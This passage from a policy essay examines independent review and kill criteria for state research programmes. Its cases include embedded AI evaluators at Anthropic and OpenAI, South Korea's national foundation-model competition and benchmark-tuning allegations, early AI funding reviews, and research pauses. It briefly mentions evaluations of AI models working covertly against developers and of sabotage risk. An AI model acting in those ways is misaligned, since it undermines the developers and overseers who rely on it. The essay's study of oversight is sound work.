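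Ignition came ten years after the 2012 deadline and almost 20 years after the laboratory's original target date. A rule that closed the facility for missing the deadline would have been a wrongful stop, at least for anyone who thinks the result was worth the cost. The friendly advisers were right when they said in 1999 and 2000 that the technical problems were serious but solvable. Their advice on cost and timing was much less useful. A government could reasonably ask a programme's own field whether a goal is possible, and ask cost estimators and engineers from outside the field how long it will take and what it will cost.

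### Fewer independent reviews in 2026

The Department of Energy, which now runs the Genesis Mission, has begun to reduce independent review. Its project management order covers buildings and major equipment costing more than $50 million. Each project must pass decision points, such as budget approval and the start of construction, and experts from outside the project team review it as it proceeds.

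In March 2025 the Energy Secretary directed changes to this order. GAO's *DOE Project Streamlining*, published in July 2026, describes how the changes affect projects of different sizes.

| Estimated cost | Change | Active projects in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $300 million | Laboratory directors may approve projects, and most independent reviews become optional | 41 |
| $300 million to $1 billion | Independent reviews only at specific decision points | 25 |
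| Above $1 billion | No change in required reviews | 14 |

The department's Office of Science has already given laboratory directors the authority to approve 20 projects, including a $150 million project at a national supercomputing centre. The directors work for the contractors that run the laboratories, so the head of the organisation building a project now decides whether it may proceed. The department's nuclear security agency does not plan to do the same, because its lawyers advised that only federal staff can hold this authority.

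Officials argue that the directors were already checking the same documents and that reviewers should concentrate on risky or struggling projects. This argument has some merit, since the Office of Science held back eight projects for reasons such as poor performance or technical complexity, and it can take the authority back if a project runs into trouble. But it has to know about the trouble first, and at Livermore the regular reports showed satisfactory progress until shortly before the overrun became public.

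The yearly peer reviews are probably the greatest loss. They take place between decision points, so they would no longer be compulsory for projects under $1 billion. Eight projects in the middle group are already under construction on schedules of about five to 12 years, which is a long time to go without an outside check. In 2008 GAO credited frequent peer reviews with helping the Office of Science catch problems early.

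It is too soon to know what the changes will do. As of March 2026, the formal revision of the order was on hold, but several offices had begun to apply parts of the revision. The department had set no targets for judging the results, though it has agreed to compare streamlined projects with others by September 2027. The order does not cover research awards like those of the Genesis Mission, so they do not get even these reviews unless the department adds its own.

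A panel of outside experts that arrives after the government has chosen a design can usually do little more than comment on how well the team is building it. GAO has recommended that the Department of Energy's nuclear cleanup office bring in experts from outside the department when it first decides what a large project is for, and the department agreed.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies have recently tried to solve the access problem by letting evaluators work inside the company. In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave what it calls employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, but evaluators can see that material and publish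 their conclusions. Anthropic also says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess.

OpenAI followed in November with four assessors, including METR, according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

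The terms differ considerably. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describe the terms for METR at Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) describe the terms for Apollo, which studies whether AI models work covertly against their developers.

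| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| Access | Employee-like, including internal tools | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for certain sensitive findings | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
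| Publication | No company veto | Nothing based on staff conversations unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

The last restriction would severely weaken a review of a state AGI project, which might never release its most capable models. Transluce's full findings will at least go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A state project could similarly send an unredacted report to a parliamentary committee with security clearance.

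Redactions are less harmful if the evaluator can comment on them. METR (2026) reviewed the full text of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by one of Anthropic's models, and assessed whether the company's redactions were justified. Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected Transluce's conclusions. Readers then know roughly what is missing, unlike Congress when it received the edited report on the laser.

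These arrangements are still open to most routes to capture. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI apart from computing and workspace. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so an evaluator may not need to depend on fees from the companies it assesses. But OpenAI reportedly considered buying another of its assessors, Goodfire, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work is meant mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work.

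Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes and METR has too few staff. METR has disclosed that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts staff from AI laboratories. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. That standard may be too strict for a field this small, but the point about authority is correct, since none of the published terms lets an evaluator stop anything.

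### Are they like bank examiners?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks. The main difference is that bank examiners have legal power. A bank cannot choose or dismiss them, and their agency can order it to change its practices. The AI evaluators are stronger in one respect, because bank examiners' findings are normally confidential.

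The record of bank examiners is mixed. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision. Beim's 2009 report found that staff were too deferential to banks and too keen on consensus among themselves. One person told Beim they had seen regulatory capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. The report relied on interviews, so it cannot show whether examiners based elsewhere would have been tougher.

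Stronger evidence comes from banks that federal and state supervisors take turns examining on a preset schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) found that federal supervisors downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state supervisors, who appeared to give more weight to the local economy. It found no evidence that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking. If this applies to AI, making reviewers wait before they can join a programme may matter less than choosing reviewers whose employer does not need the programme to succeed.

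Close supervision can also work well. The largest banks in each Federal Reserve district get extra attention from supervisors, so a bank may get more attention than one of the same size in another district. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares such banks. Those that got more attention had less risky loans, and they did not grow more slowly or earn less.

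None of this research isolates the effect of basing examiners inside the bank, but it suggests that more scrutiny is useful and that examiners' loyalties affect their verdicts. Alternating between two supervisors also helps reveal errors, because a large gap between their ratings shows that at least one of them is wrong.

### Do outsiders know enough?

Programme managers often object that outsiders know too little to judge them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar case for placing evaluators inside AI companies. Tests on a finished model come too late to catch dangers that arise while the company is training it or using it internally. Outsiders also cannot see how well the company's safety procedures work. Apollo is becoming an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument is sound.

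However, outsiders lack information partly because people inside the programme withhold it. The contractor at Livermore missed the overrun because the people who knew about it kept quiet. A government can give one team long-term access to collect the facts and ask a separate panel, whose members never work inside the programme, to judge them. The embedded team may still grow too friendly with the staff, but it would not decide whether the staff keep their jobs.

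A panel can include some insiders if they are in the minority. *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, a 2026 proposal for a company's review body, gives four of seven seats to the company's AI researchers, two to the division that sells to governments and one to an independent expert. That is too many insiders for a termination review, but two of the proposal's other rules are worth copying. Staff would receive a yearly count of how often leaders had overruled the body. Leaders would also have to give 30 days' notice and disclose any unresolved findings before changing the body's structure. Scientists from rival fields would also be useful members because they know enough to ask hard questions and may want the money for their own work, as the physicists who testified against the Super Collider did.

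Rotating auditors, a popular remedy, did little to prevent false reports in Gujarat despite the three-year limit, because the next auditor needed the factory's business just as much. Rotation can help if the programme has no say in choosing the successor. A panel also loses knowledge when members leave, so replacing a third of it each year is better than replacing everyone at once.

Foreign reviewers do not depend on the ministry for grants, and their countries would not lose jobs if the programme closed, but they may still share the field's optimism. They would suit an open competition such as SPRIND's better than a military AGI project, where security rules would exclude most of them and officials might suspect the rest of wanting the project to fail.

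For secret work, the Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres, which already have cleared staff and secure computers. It suggests a budget of $30 million to $75 million for the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. The centres would report that a model exceeds a threshold, that it does not, or that the result is undetermined, which is better than forcing a yes or no. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they depend for money on the agency that sponsors them rather than on AI companies. If the Pentagon ran an AGI project, a centre it sponsored would therefore be reviewing its own funder. Livermore is also a federally funded research centre, which is a further reason for caution.

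An adversarial team's job is to make the strongest honest case for stopping. This directly addresses shared belief by giving somebody a professional reason to doubt. The engineer at Livermore had a similar task and found the overrun within about three months, but reported it to the laser director, who kept it from the department. An adversarial team should therefore report directly to the panel. The programme should also reply to the team's case, because people paid to look for faults will find some in any large project, including one that should continue.

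## How should progress be judged when the frontier moves?

A ministry that writes a progress criterion for AI in 2026 may have to apply it in 2030. By then the frontier, meaning the best models in the world, will probably have advanced a long way. A threshold that looked ambitious in 2026 may be easy to meet and no longer a worthwhile goal. Funders have struggled with related problems since the 1960s.

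### Three early verdicts

In 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer that translated Russian sentences with a vocabulary of about 250 words and six rules of grammar. Its developers thought machine translation might be solved within three to five years. By the mid-1960s US agencies had spent about $20 million on machine translation, and they asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The Academy's Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) reported in 1966.

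ALPAC judged the research by its usefulness to the government. It found no shortage of human translators, and it considered machine translation slower, less accurate and about twice as expensive as human translation. It saw no "immediate or predictable prospect" of a useful system. It still wanted the government to fund basic research on language and computers, and tools to help human translators. But the agencies cut funding for machine translation so sharply that American work on it took more than a decade to recover.

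ALPAC was right about the systems of its day. Good machine translation arrived only after researchers replaced handwritten rules with statistics and later neural networks, which needed far more text and computing power than anyone had in 1966. Another five years of the old projects would hardly have helped. But the goal was sound, since free software now translates most everyday text well enough to use. ALPAC had not ruled out good machine translation, but the agencies acted as if it had.

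The British review of 1973 was the opinion of one person, James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge whom the Science Research Council had asked for an outsider's view of AI. He approved of practical automation and of using computers to study the brain, but thought that work on robots and general problem-solving programs, which was meant to link the two, had failed. His main technical argument concerned how fast the number of possibilities a program must search grows with the length of a plan. With ten choices at each step, a five-step plan has 100,000 versions and a ten-step plan has ten billion. After the report, AI research in Britain shrank to a few universities, and the government did not fund it on a large scale again until the 1980s.

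Lighthill was right that the search methods of the time would not scale up. His report was wrong to treat general-purpose AI as a dead end, because single models now translate, write software and solve mathematical problems. It also set no measure of progress or date for assessing it, so nobody could have used the report to decide in 1978 whether the field had recovered.

The US defence research agency DARPA took more care with its Speech Understanding Research programme, which ran from 1971 to 1976 and cost about $15 million. A study group under the computer scientist Allen Newell wrote the specification before the work began, and Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy system met it.

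| | Specification of 1971 | Harpy in 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Speakers | Many, all cooperative | Five |
| Adjustment to each speaker | Slight | 20 training sentences |
| Grammar | Highly artificial | About 33 possible next words on average |
| Sentences misunderstood | Fewer than 10 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Speed | A few times slower than speech, on a computer running 100 million instructions a second | 28 million instructions for each second of speech |

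DARPA nevertheless declined to fund a planned five-year successor. Accounts of its reasons differ. Harpy took more than a minute to process one second of speech on the researchers' computers, and users could say only the sentences its grammar allowed. DARPA's new director, George Heilmeier, wanted research with a clear military use. The agency and the researchers also disagreed about whether such a restricted test had met the real goal.

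The specification's weak point was that it set no minimum difficulty for the grammar. A system from the company BBN understood fewer than half of its test sentences, but its grammar allowed nearly 200 possible next words. The speech scientist Dennis Klatt pointed out in a 1977 review that such differences made the systems hard to compare.

DARPA had good reason to think Harpy was not close to a usable product, but ending the whole effort now looks like a mistake. Harpy's search method, which kept only the most promising candidates at each step, remained in use in speech recognition for decades, and DARPA returned to the subject in the 1980s. The researchers had passed their test, but DARPA had never promised them anything for passing. A progress criterion protects a good programme only if the funder also commits to doing something when the programme passes.

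### South Korea's national model project

South Korea began its competition to build a national foundation model in June 2025. It aimed for at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). Five teams received support such as graphics chips and data, and the science ministry planned to remove one team at each stage until two remained.

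The first stage ended in January 2026. The ministry judged the five teams by benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) and the opinions of experts and users. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* reports that LG AI Research led with 90.2 points out of 100, while the five teams averaged 79.7. The ministry had planned to remove one team but removed two, NC AI and Naver Cloud.

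Naver Cloud did well enough on the benchmarks but failed a requirement for originality, because its model included open-source video and audio components that the team had not retrained from scratch. This pass-or-fail requirement worked as a kill criterion for a project. It ended the participation of one of the country's best-known internet companies, which accepted the decision.

After removing two teams, the ministry reopened one place because it wanted four teams in the second stage, according to Digital Today. Even the two removed teams could apply, but Naver declined. The place went to Motif Technologies, a start-up that had failed to get in the first time.

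### How the best benchmark score came last

In August 2026 the ministry removed Motif, although its model had scored well above the other three on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. *모티프 'Motif 3', 독파모 글로벌 평가 '1위'* (서, 2026) explains that the index combines nine tests of skills such as reasoning, knowledge and coding. The top model on the index, a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus, scored 63, according to Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026). ZDNet Korea's *이의 제기에 공개된 독파모 점수* (2026) gives the teams' total scores, which the ministry published later.

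| Team | Index score | Share of the leading model's score | Ministry's total out of 100 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 35 | 56% | 70.6 | Advanced |
| Upstage | 37 | 59% | 69.9 | Advanced |
| LG AI Research | 31 | 49% | 69.0 | Advanced |
| Motif | 47 | 75% | 65.8 | Removed |

A model needed about 60 points to reach 95 per cent of the leading model's score. Money Today gives the requirement as 57, which would be right only if the leading model had scored 60. On either figure, all four teams missed the target by a wide margin. The ministry removed the team that had come closest.

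The ministry allotted 40 points to benchmarks, 35 to expert opinion and 25 to user opinion. *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개* (서, 2026) gives the average and highest scores for each part.

| Part | Maximum | Motif | Average of the four teams | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 25 | 11.9 | 9.5 | 11.9 (Motif) |
| Korean government benchmark | 15 | 12.7 | 13.1 | 13.4 (SK Telecom) |
| Ten outside experts | 35 | 27.1 | 28.8 | 29.5 (LG) |
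| Users | 25 | 14.1 | 17.6 | 19.1 |

The ministry in effect divided each index score by four to convert it into points, so Motif's lead of 16 over LG on the index became about four points. A model would have needed an index score of 100 to earn all 25 points, and even the leading model would have earned only about 16. If the ministry had given the leading model the full 25 and scaled the others to match, Motif's lead over LG on this part would have grown to more than six points, but Motif would still have come last overall by about one point.

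The user scores had a bigger effect. Ratings from 49 heads of AI start-ups counted for 15 points, and those from 185 members of the public counted for ten. Without the user scores, Motif had 51.7 points out of 75 and its three rivals averaged about 51.1, so at least one rival must have been behind Motif until the ministry added them. *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* (안, 2026) reports that Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, said no single part had been decisive, but the published scores suggest otherwise.

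Users may have had good reasons for preferring the other models, because a model can do well on tests and still be awkward to use. But they knew which company had made each one, and SK Telecom and LG, unlike Motif, are household names in South Korea. Hiding company and model names in the next stage would be an easy improvement. The ministry and the remaining teams were discussing this in November, according to 김 (2026), in *독파모 3차 평가, 개발사 가리는 '블라인드' 검토*.

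### Motif's objection

Motif at first accepted the result, then objected nine days later (유, 2026, *모티프, '승복' 9일 만에 '번복'*). Its requests included detailed scores, the experts' reasons, and an answer on whether the user tests had been blind (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). It did not ask to enter the third stage. Until then, the ministry had published only averages and the highest score for each part, saying it wanted to avoid harming the companies.

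The ministry replied that all the teams had agreed to the criteria beforehand. It had also given more weight to usability after the first stage, raising one part of the expert score from 10 points to 15. The ministry then published the totals, and Motif questioned how it had chosen and instructed the experts. Rival companies told ZDNet Korea that Motif kept changing its complaint. One said that naming the experts would prevent them from serving again, and that few people in the country were qualified to serve. But another rival agreed that nobody outside could tell how the ministry had picked the panel or what earned a high mark.

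The government dismissed Motif's objection on 10 September. ZDNet Korea's *모티프 독파모 이의제기 기각* (2026) reports that the letter gave no reasons, although the ministry promised to explain the decision to Motif separately. The ministry may well have followed its rules. But without the reasons, outsiders can't tell whether removing Motif was a wrongful stop, and future teams can't learn what the experts wanted.

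안 (2026), in *독파모 2차 평가가 남긴 것*, argues that removing any of the four would have caused a row, because the government had never decided what kind of project it was running. This seems right. Motif had the best claim to stay if the aim was to get close to the frontier. But if the aim was a product that Korean offices and factories would use, the user scores deserved their weight and the 95 per cent target was irrelevant.

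### After the missed target

Missing the target had no automatic consequence for the programme. The ministry could remove a team at each stage, but no result could end the competition. On the day it removed Motif, the ministry said it was thinking of concentrating its money on one effort at the frontier. In late September, Korean media reported that the ministry was considering whether to hold the last evaluation. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, then promised the project would continue.

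In October the ministry presented a second programme with 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) of public money. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that 3.9 trillion won would pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won for training data. The state would invest in return for shares, possibly through a special company, and private investors would have to match its money. For comparison, the ministry valued six months of chips for the three remaining teams in the third stage at about 120 billion won.

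The ministry also described the older project differently. Bae told the National Assembly that its purpose was to spread AI through industry and the public sector as well as to develop a world-class model. He said the government wanted to bring the teams' models closer to the open-weight models used around the world, whose developers let others download them (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). This goal has no numerical target and is probably easier to meet than 95 per cent of the best model's performance.

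Ryu gave the government's reasons for rethinking the project in an interview in *독파모 끝까지 간다* (이, 2026). The rethink began in April 2026, when Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview. Companies and experts told the ministry that competition had moved to a different scale and that the existing project was too small to respond. Bae later cited cybersecurity threats and unsolved problems facing humanity as further reasons. Ryu denied that the project had failed, and said it had aimed at a moving target from the start, with goals and tests the ministry would adjust at each stage.

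Some of this is persuasive. Splitting chips between several teams is a poor way to train one very large model, and the participating companies themselves said that competing at the frontier would take a pooled effort. But the progress of foreign models can't excuse the miss. A target of 95 per cent of the frontier rises when the frontier does, so the government accepted the risk of foreign progress when it chose the target. The lawmaker Han Dong-hoon similarly said that American and Chinese AI had been advancing when the project began and that "what was lacking was our strategy".

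Two academics who spoke to Lee had different worries. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubted that anyone would use the older project's models if the new programme produced a better one, and wondered whether the government was continuing the competition only to honour its own policy. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University recalled that the older project had also set out to build what was then a frontier model, and wanted the government to say clearly what the new programme should achieve and how long it would take.

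The decision was also hard to trace. At a parliamentary audit on 6 October, the lawmaker Park Jeong-ha asked who had decided to invest such a sum, and where. According to 서 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제*, Bae answered that he had proposed it himself and discussed it with the finance authorities and the president's office, but that some of the minutes were not yet written up.

It is too early to call this escalation of commitment. The government may be right that a small frontier project is useless and a large one worthwhile. If so, a poor result from the small one is no reason to avoid the large one. The requirement for private money could be a real test, because investors may refuse. Still, a programme that missed its target has led to a much larger one, and the main trigger was a foreign company's model.

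The National Assembly approved the 2027 budget on 2 December. *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부* (김, 2026) reports that the budget includes 4.6 trillion won to start work on a top-tier model. In October, the government planned to invite applications once the budget passed and choose the recipients as early as February. The older competition is now in its third stage. The ministry expects to choose the final two teams in mid-February 2027 and support them for a further stage.

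### Four ways to measure progress

An invented example shows how much the choice of measure matters. In 2026 a national model scores 50 on a test and the world's best model scores 60. By 2028 the national model scores 65 and the best model scores 90. The ministry had considered four criteria at the start.

| Measure | Threshold | Result in 2028 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed score | At least 60 | 65 | Continue |
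| Share of the frontier | At least 80 per cent | 72 per cent, down from 83 | Stop |
| Rank among entrants | In the top two of four | First | Continue |
| Usefulness | Half of the trial offices prefer it to the best alternative | 30 per cent prefer it | Stop |

**A fixed score** is the easiest to enforce. The team knows from the first day what it must do, and the ministry can't blame or credit anyone else for the result. DARPA's specification for speech was a fixed score. The main danger is that the test saturates, meaning that nearly every serious model scores close to the maximum. GLUE, a set of language tests, came out in 2018. The best models passed its estimate of human performance within about a year, so a kill criterion based on it would soon have stopped no programmes.

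Saturation also makes a test useless for choosing between teams. In South Korea's second stage, the four teams averaged 13.1 out of 15 on the government's benchmark, and only 0.7 points separated the best from the worst. In the first stage, LG had received a perfect score from users. Harder tests postpone the problem, but their thresholds may be so far above current performance that nobody can say whether they are realistic.

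Teams can also tune a model to a known test. In August 2026 AfterQuery, an American company that sells training data, announced that it had been the "sole data partner" for Motif's model and advertised the model's results on several benchmarks. Two of them, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and τ³-Banking, were part of the Artificial Analysis index at the time. Motif replied that it had bought data on many kinds of task to improve the model's general capability, which then raised its scores, according to inews24's *'독파모 탈락' 모티프 대표 '벤치맥싱 아니다' 항변* (2026).

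Both accounts could be true, since practising for an exam often teaches something. Artificial Analysis told the ministry that it had found no sign of systematic memorisation or overfitting, and the ministry did not hold the allegation against Motif. But Artificial Analysis sees only a model's answers, and industry sources in 서 (2026), *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토*, point out that these do not reveal what data a team trained on. A stronger check would compare the model's gain on the published tests with its gain on new tests of the same skills. If it gains 15 points on the published tests but only two on the new ones, most of the improvement is specific to the published tests.

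**A share of the frontier** avoids saturation as long as the leading models have room to improve, and it suits a programme meant to keep up. But the result also depends on how much the leading companies improve. In the example, the national model improved by 15 points and failed, but it could have passed without improving if those companies had stood still. Companies may also keep their best models private, in which case the ministry would overestimate its model's share of the frontier.

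A model's benchmark score, expressed as a percentage of the leader's, is also easy to misread. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing earns about 25 points out of 100. A model with 70 points has 78 per cent of the score of a leader with 90, but only 69 per cent if the ministry first subtracts the 25 points from both. Near the top of the scale, the percentage can hide a large difference in error rates. A model with 95 per cent of the leader's 90 points gets 14.5 per cent of the questions wrong, while the leader gets 10 per cent wrong, so the model makes 45 per cent more mistakes.

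Measuring a model's lag behind the frontier in months would often be better than measuring it as a percentage. A ministry could require its model to match what the best released model could do 18 months earlier. This threshold still rises with the frontier, but the team knows the required score a year and a half ahead. A minister could also see how long the country would have to wait if it used other people's models instead, which a percentage doesn't show. For a fair comparison, the ministry would need to keep the old tests and the old models' results on them.

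Judging teams by their **rank among entrants**, as SPRIND does in its staged cuts, means the ministry doesn't have to forecast the frontier. But rank can't show when to end a programme, because some entrant always comes first. South Korea could have completed its competition on schedule with two winners at half the frontier's level.

Rank also depends heavily on how the organisers combine scores, as the effect of the user opinions on Motif shows. Eliminated companies lose funding, and Ryu acknowledged that the competition had also left a stigma on them. If that stigma keeps strong companies out of the next competition, finishing first will be less of an achievement.

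**Usefulness** is closest to what taxpayers are paying for, and the only one of the four that would have exposed Harpy's limits. ALPAC shows how judging research by its usefulness can go wrong. A method that will be valuable in 30 years may have no users now, so a strict test of usefulness suits a programme that promises a product, but not one that explores new ideas.

Progress is also hard to measure. In *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게* (서, 2026), several experts want the ministry to replace general impressions with reproducible results. Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University suggests measuring response times, running costs and how well a model works with other software, and holding trials in industry and public services. Park Seung-hee, an executive at a Korean data company, warns that users may be reacting to the interface or to outside tools, and says the ministry should therefore record exactly which version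 and system it tested.

Lee would use a foreign index only as a pass mark or for 20 to 30 per cent of the total, because otherwise the national budget would be spent on climbing a foreign leaderboard. This is a fair worry, but one of the competing companies told ZDNet Korea that cutting the weight of benchmarks would give more power to the expert scores, which are the least transparent part.

A government that sponsors an AI programme can raise its customer count by placing orders, so the count is less objective than it seems. Ko Byung-chul of Keimyung University wants the South Korean government to be the first customer for domestic AI, so that young companies can build a sales record. That may be good industrial policy, but it would ruin adoption as a measure of progress. Only customers who are free to choose a foreign model, and who would pay a similar price for either, provide good evidence.

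Evaluators must compare a national model with the alternatives, because a hospital may find it useful and still do better with one it can download for free. A government may accept somewhat lower quality in return for control over its own data and supply, but it should decide before the tests how much lower.

The most informative pair of criteria for ending a whole programme is probably a maximum delay behind the frontier and a comparison with the best available alternative. A team would find it hard to meet both by tuning to one test. A fixed score suits narrower promises, such as a model that diagnoses particular diseases, where good performance means the same thing in 2030 as in 2026.

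Ryu is right that a ministry will sometimes have to change its tests. It can keep a record of progress by running the old and new tests side by side for one stage. South Korea changed its mix of benchmarks between January and August, and LG's total fell from 90.2 to 69.0. Those two totals don't show whether LG's model had got better or worse.

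## Have governments stopped their own research because it was dangerous?

A programme can make excellent progress and still be too dangerous to continue. Governments have faced this problem in climate engineering, virology, nuclear weapons and aviation. They stopped some of the work, but hardly ever because it had crossed a safety limit set in advance.

### The SPICE balloon test

In 2010 three British research councils funded SPICE, a project on whether particles high in the atmosphere could cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. It cost £1.6 million, according to The Engineer's *Cancellation for field study in climate-change project*. Most of the work took place in laboratories and on computers, but the team also planned an outdoor test in which a tethered balloon would lift a hose to one kilometre to spray 150 litres of water. A working system would have needed a pipe about 20 kilometres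 long.

The water was harmless, so the main worry was where the research might lead. The councils made the test subject to a stage gate, a review that a project must pass before its next stage can begin. The review panel included atmospheric scientists, engineers, social scientists and an adviser to an environmental group. *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten, 2013) describes the panel's five criteria and its June 2011 decision.

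| Criterion | Panel's view |
|---|---|
| The team has identified the risks of the test and can keep them acceptable | Broadly met |
| The test complies with the relevant regulations | Broadly met |
| The team explains clearly what the project is and what it is for | More work needed |
| The team has described future uses and effects, and how to keep them under review | More work needed |
| The team has ways of finding out what the public and interested groups think | More work needed |

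The team announced the test in mid-September, and more than 50 organisations signed a petition against it. Some feared that even studying such methods would give politicians an excuse not to cut emissions. The funders announced a delay on 29 September. The project's leader, Matthew Watson, wrote in *Testbed delay* (The Reluctant Geoengineer, 2011) that the gate panel had recommended the delay and the team supported it.

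The team cancelled the test in May 2012. Watson gave the reasons in The Reluctant Geoengineer's *Testbed news* (2012). No international agreement governed such research, and Watson personally found the test somewhat premature, though many colleagues disagreed. Another reason was a patent application for the delivery technology, filed before anyone had proposed SPICE. The team had agreed not to profit from its results, and most members learned the details of the application only a year into the project. Resolving these issues would take time, and the test was useful only if its results came early enough to improve the team's computer models. Watson therefore thought that postponing the test again would amount to cancelling it.

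The patent applicants were a SPICE investigator and a consultant who had advised the workshop that led to the project. Nature's *A charter for geoengineering* reports that Watson called the conflict of interest a decisive factor. None of the five criteria covered patents.

*Governing science and technology responsibly*, a university's submission to the REF, claims that the framework behind the criteria led to the test's withdrawal. The REF is Britain's national assessment of university research, and universities earn money from it by showing that their work had an effect. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten claim less, although two of them had developed the framework. The gate probably contributed mainly by delaying the test. The test could not go ahead without clearance, so the consultation and the patent dispute used up the time in which it would have been worth doing. If the default had been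 to proceed unless the panel objected in time, the balloon might well have flown that autumn.

Watson hoped the cancellation would allow an unhurried debate about rules. In May 2026 NERC (2026), one of the original funders, still intended to develop a framework for this kind of research with the government and ARIA, Britain's agency for high-risk research.

### The American pause on pathogen research

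Gain-of-function research gives a microbe new or stronger properties. Some of it makes dangerous viruses more dangerous, to help scientists recognise natural threats earlier or prepare vaccines. GAO's *High-Risk Research* (January 2023) traces official concern to two bird flu studies published in 2012 and a series of accidents in 2014. In one accident, government staff mistakenly sent live anthrax bacteria to another laboratory. In another, researchers found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a cold room.

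On 17 October 2014 the U.S. government paused new funding for work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious (U.S. Government, 2014). The pause followed accidents at federal laboratories that year, including one in which a laboratory sent out a bird flu sample contaminated with the dangerous H5N1 strain. The accidents were evidence about how carefully federal laboratories worked in general, but nobody had shown that the paused projects themselves were unsafe. That evidence was a reasonable basis for pausing research that could start a pandemic, since waiting for an enhanced virus to escape would have defeated the purpose.

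The pause was weaker than it sounded. In its answers to researchers' questions, the U.S. Government (2014) said that work under contract had stopped, but that it was only asking researchers with existing grants to pause voluntarily. As with American weapons programmes, the sponsor could also grant waivers. The head of a funding agency could make a written exception if the work was urgently necessary for public health or national security. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder, eventually identified 21 affected projects. NIH director Francis Collins said that ten of them had received exceptions, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*.

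The government had planned to finish its review and end the pause in less than a year, but the pause lasted 38 months. It ended on 19 December 2017, when the health department issued a new review procedure and NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* lifted the restriction. Collins said the 11 projects that had not received exceptions were probably obsolete by then, and he expected anyone who wanted to resume to apply again. No official had decided to terminate these projects, but like the British balloon test, they ended because the pause outlasted their usefulness.

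### Who decided what needed a review?

Under the 2017 procedure, an agency had to refer a proposal to a group in the health department if it "reasonably anticipated" that the work would create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen with pandemic potential. The group then made a recommendation, which the agency did not have to follow. The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says* reports that the group had reviewed three proposals by January 2023, all from NIH. By July 2025 the total was four, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026). Researchers changed three of these or removed parts of them, and the fourth received no funding.

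The campaign group U.S. Right to Know argues that this is too few. Its *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say* points out that NIH's infectious diseases institute paid for nearly all such work and also decided which proposals to refer. GAO's test for overseeing rare but very damaging events is that the overseer should be structurally separate from the people it oversees. An institute that screens its own proposals is easily captured, and it fails this test at the most important step, because a review cannot stop a project that is never referred to it.

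However, few referrals could mean that the procedure worked. The institute's screening committee could let researchers undergo a full review, remove the risky work, or submit a different proposal. Some researchers may have dropped dangerous plans to avoid the review. A count of referrals would miss those plans, just as a count of cancelled weapons misses weapons whose managers controlled costs.

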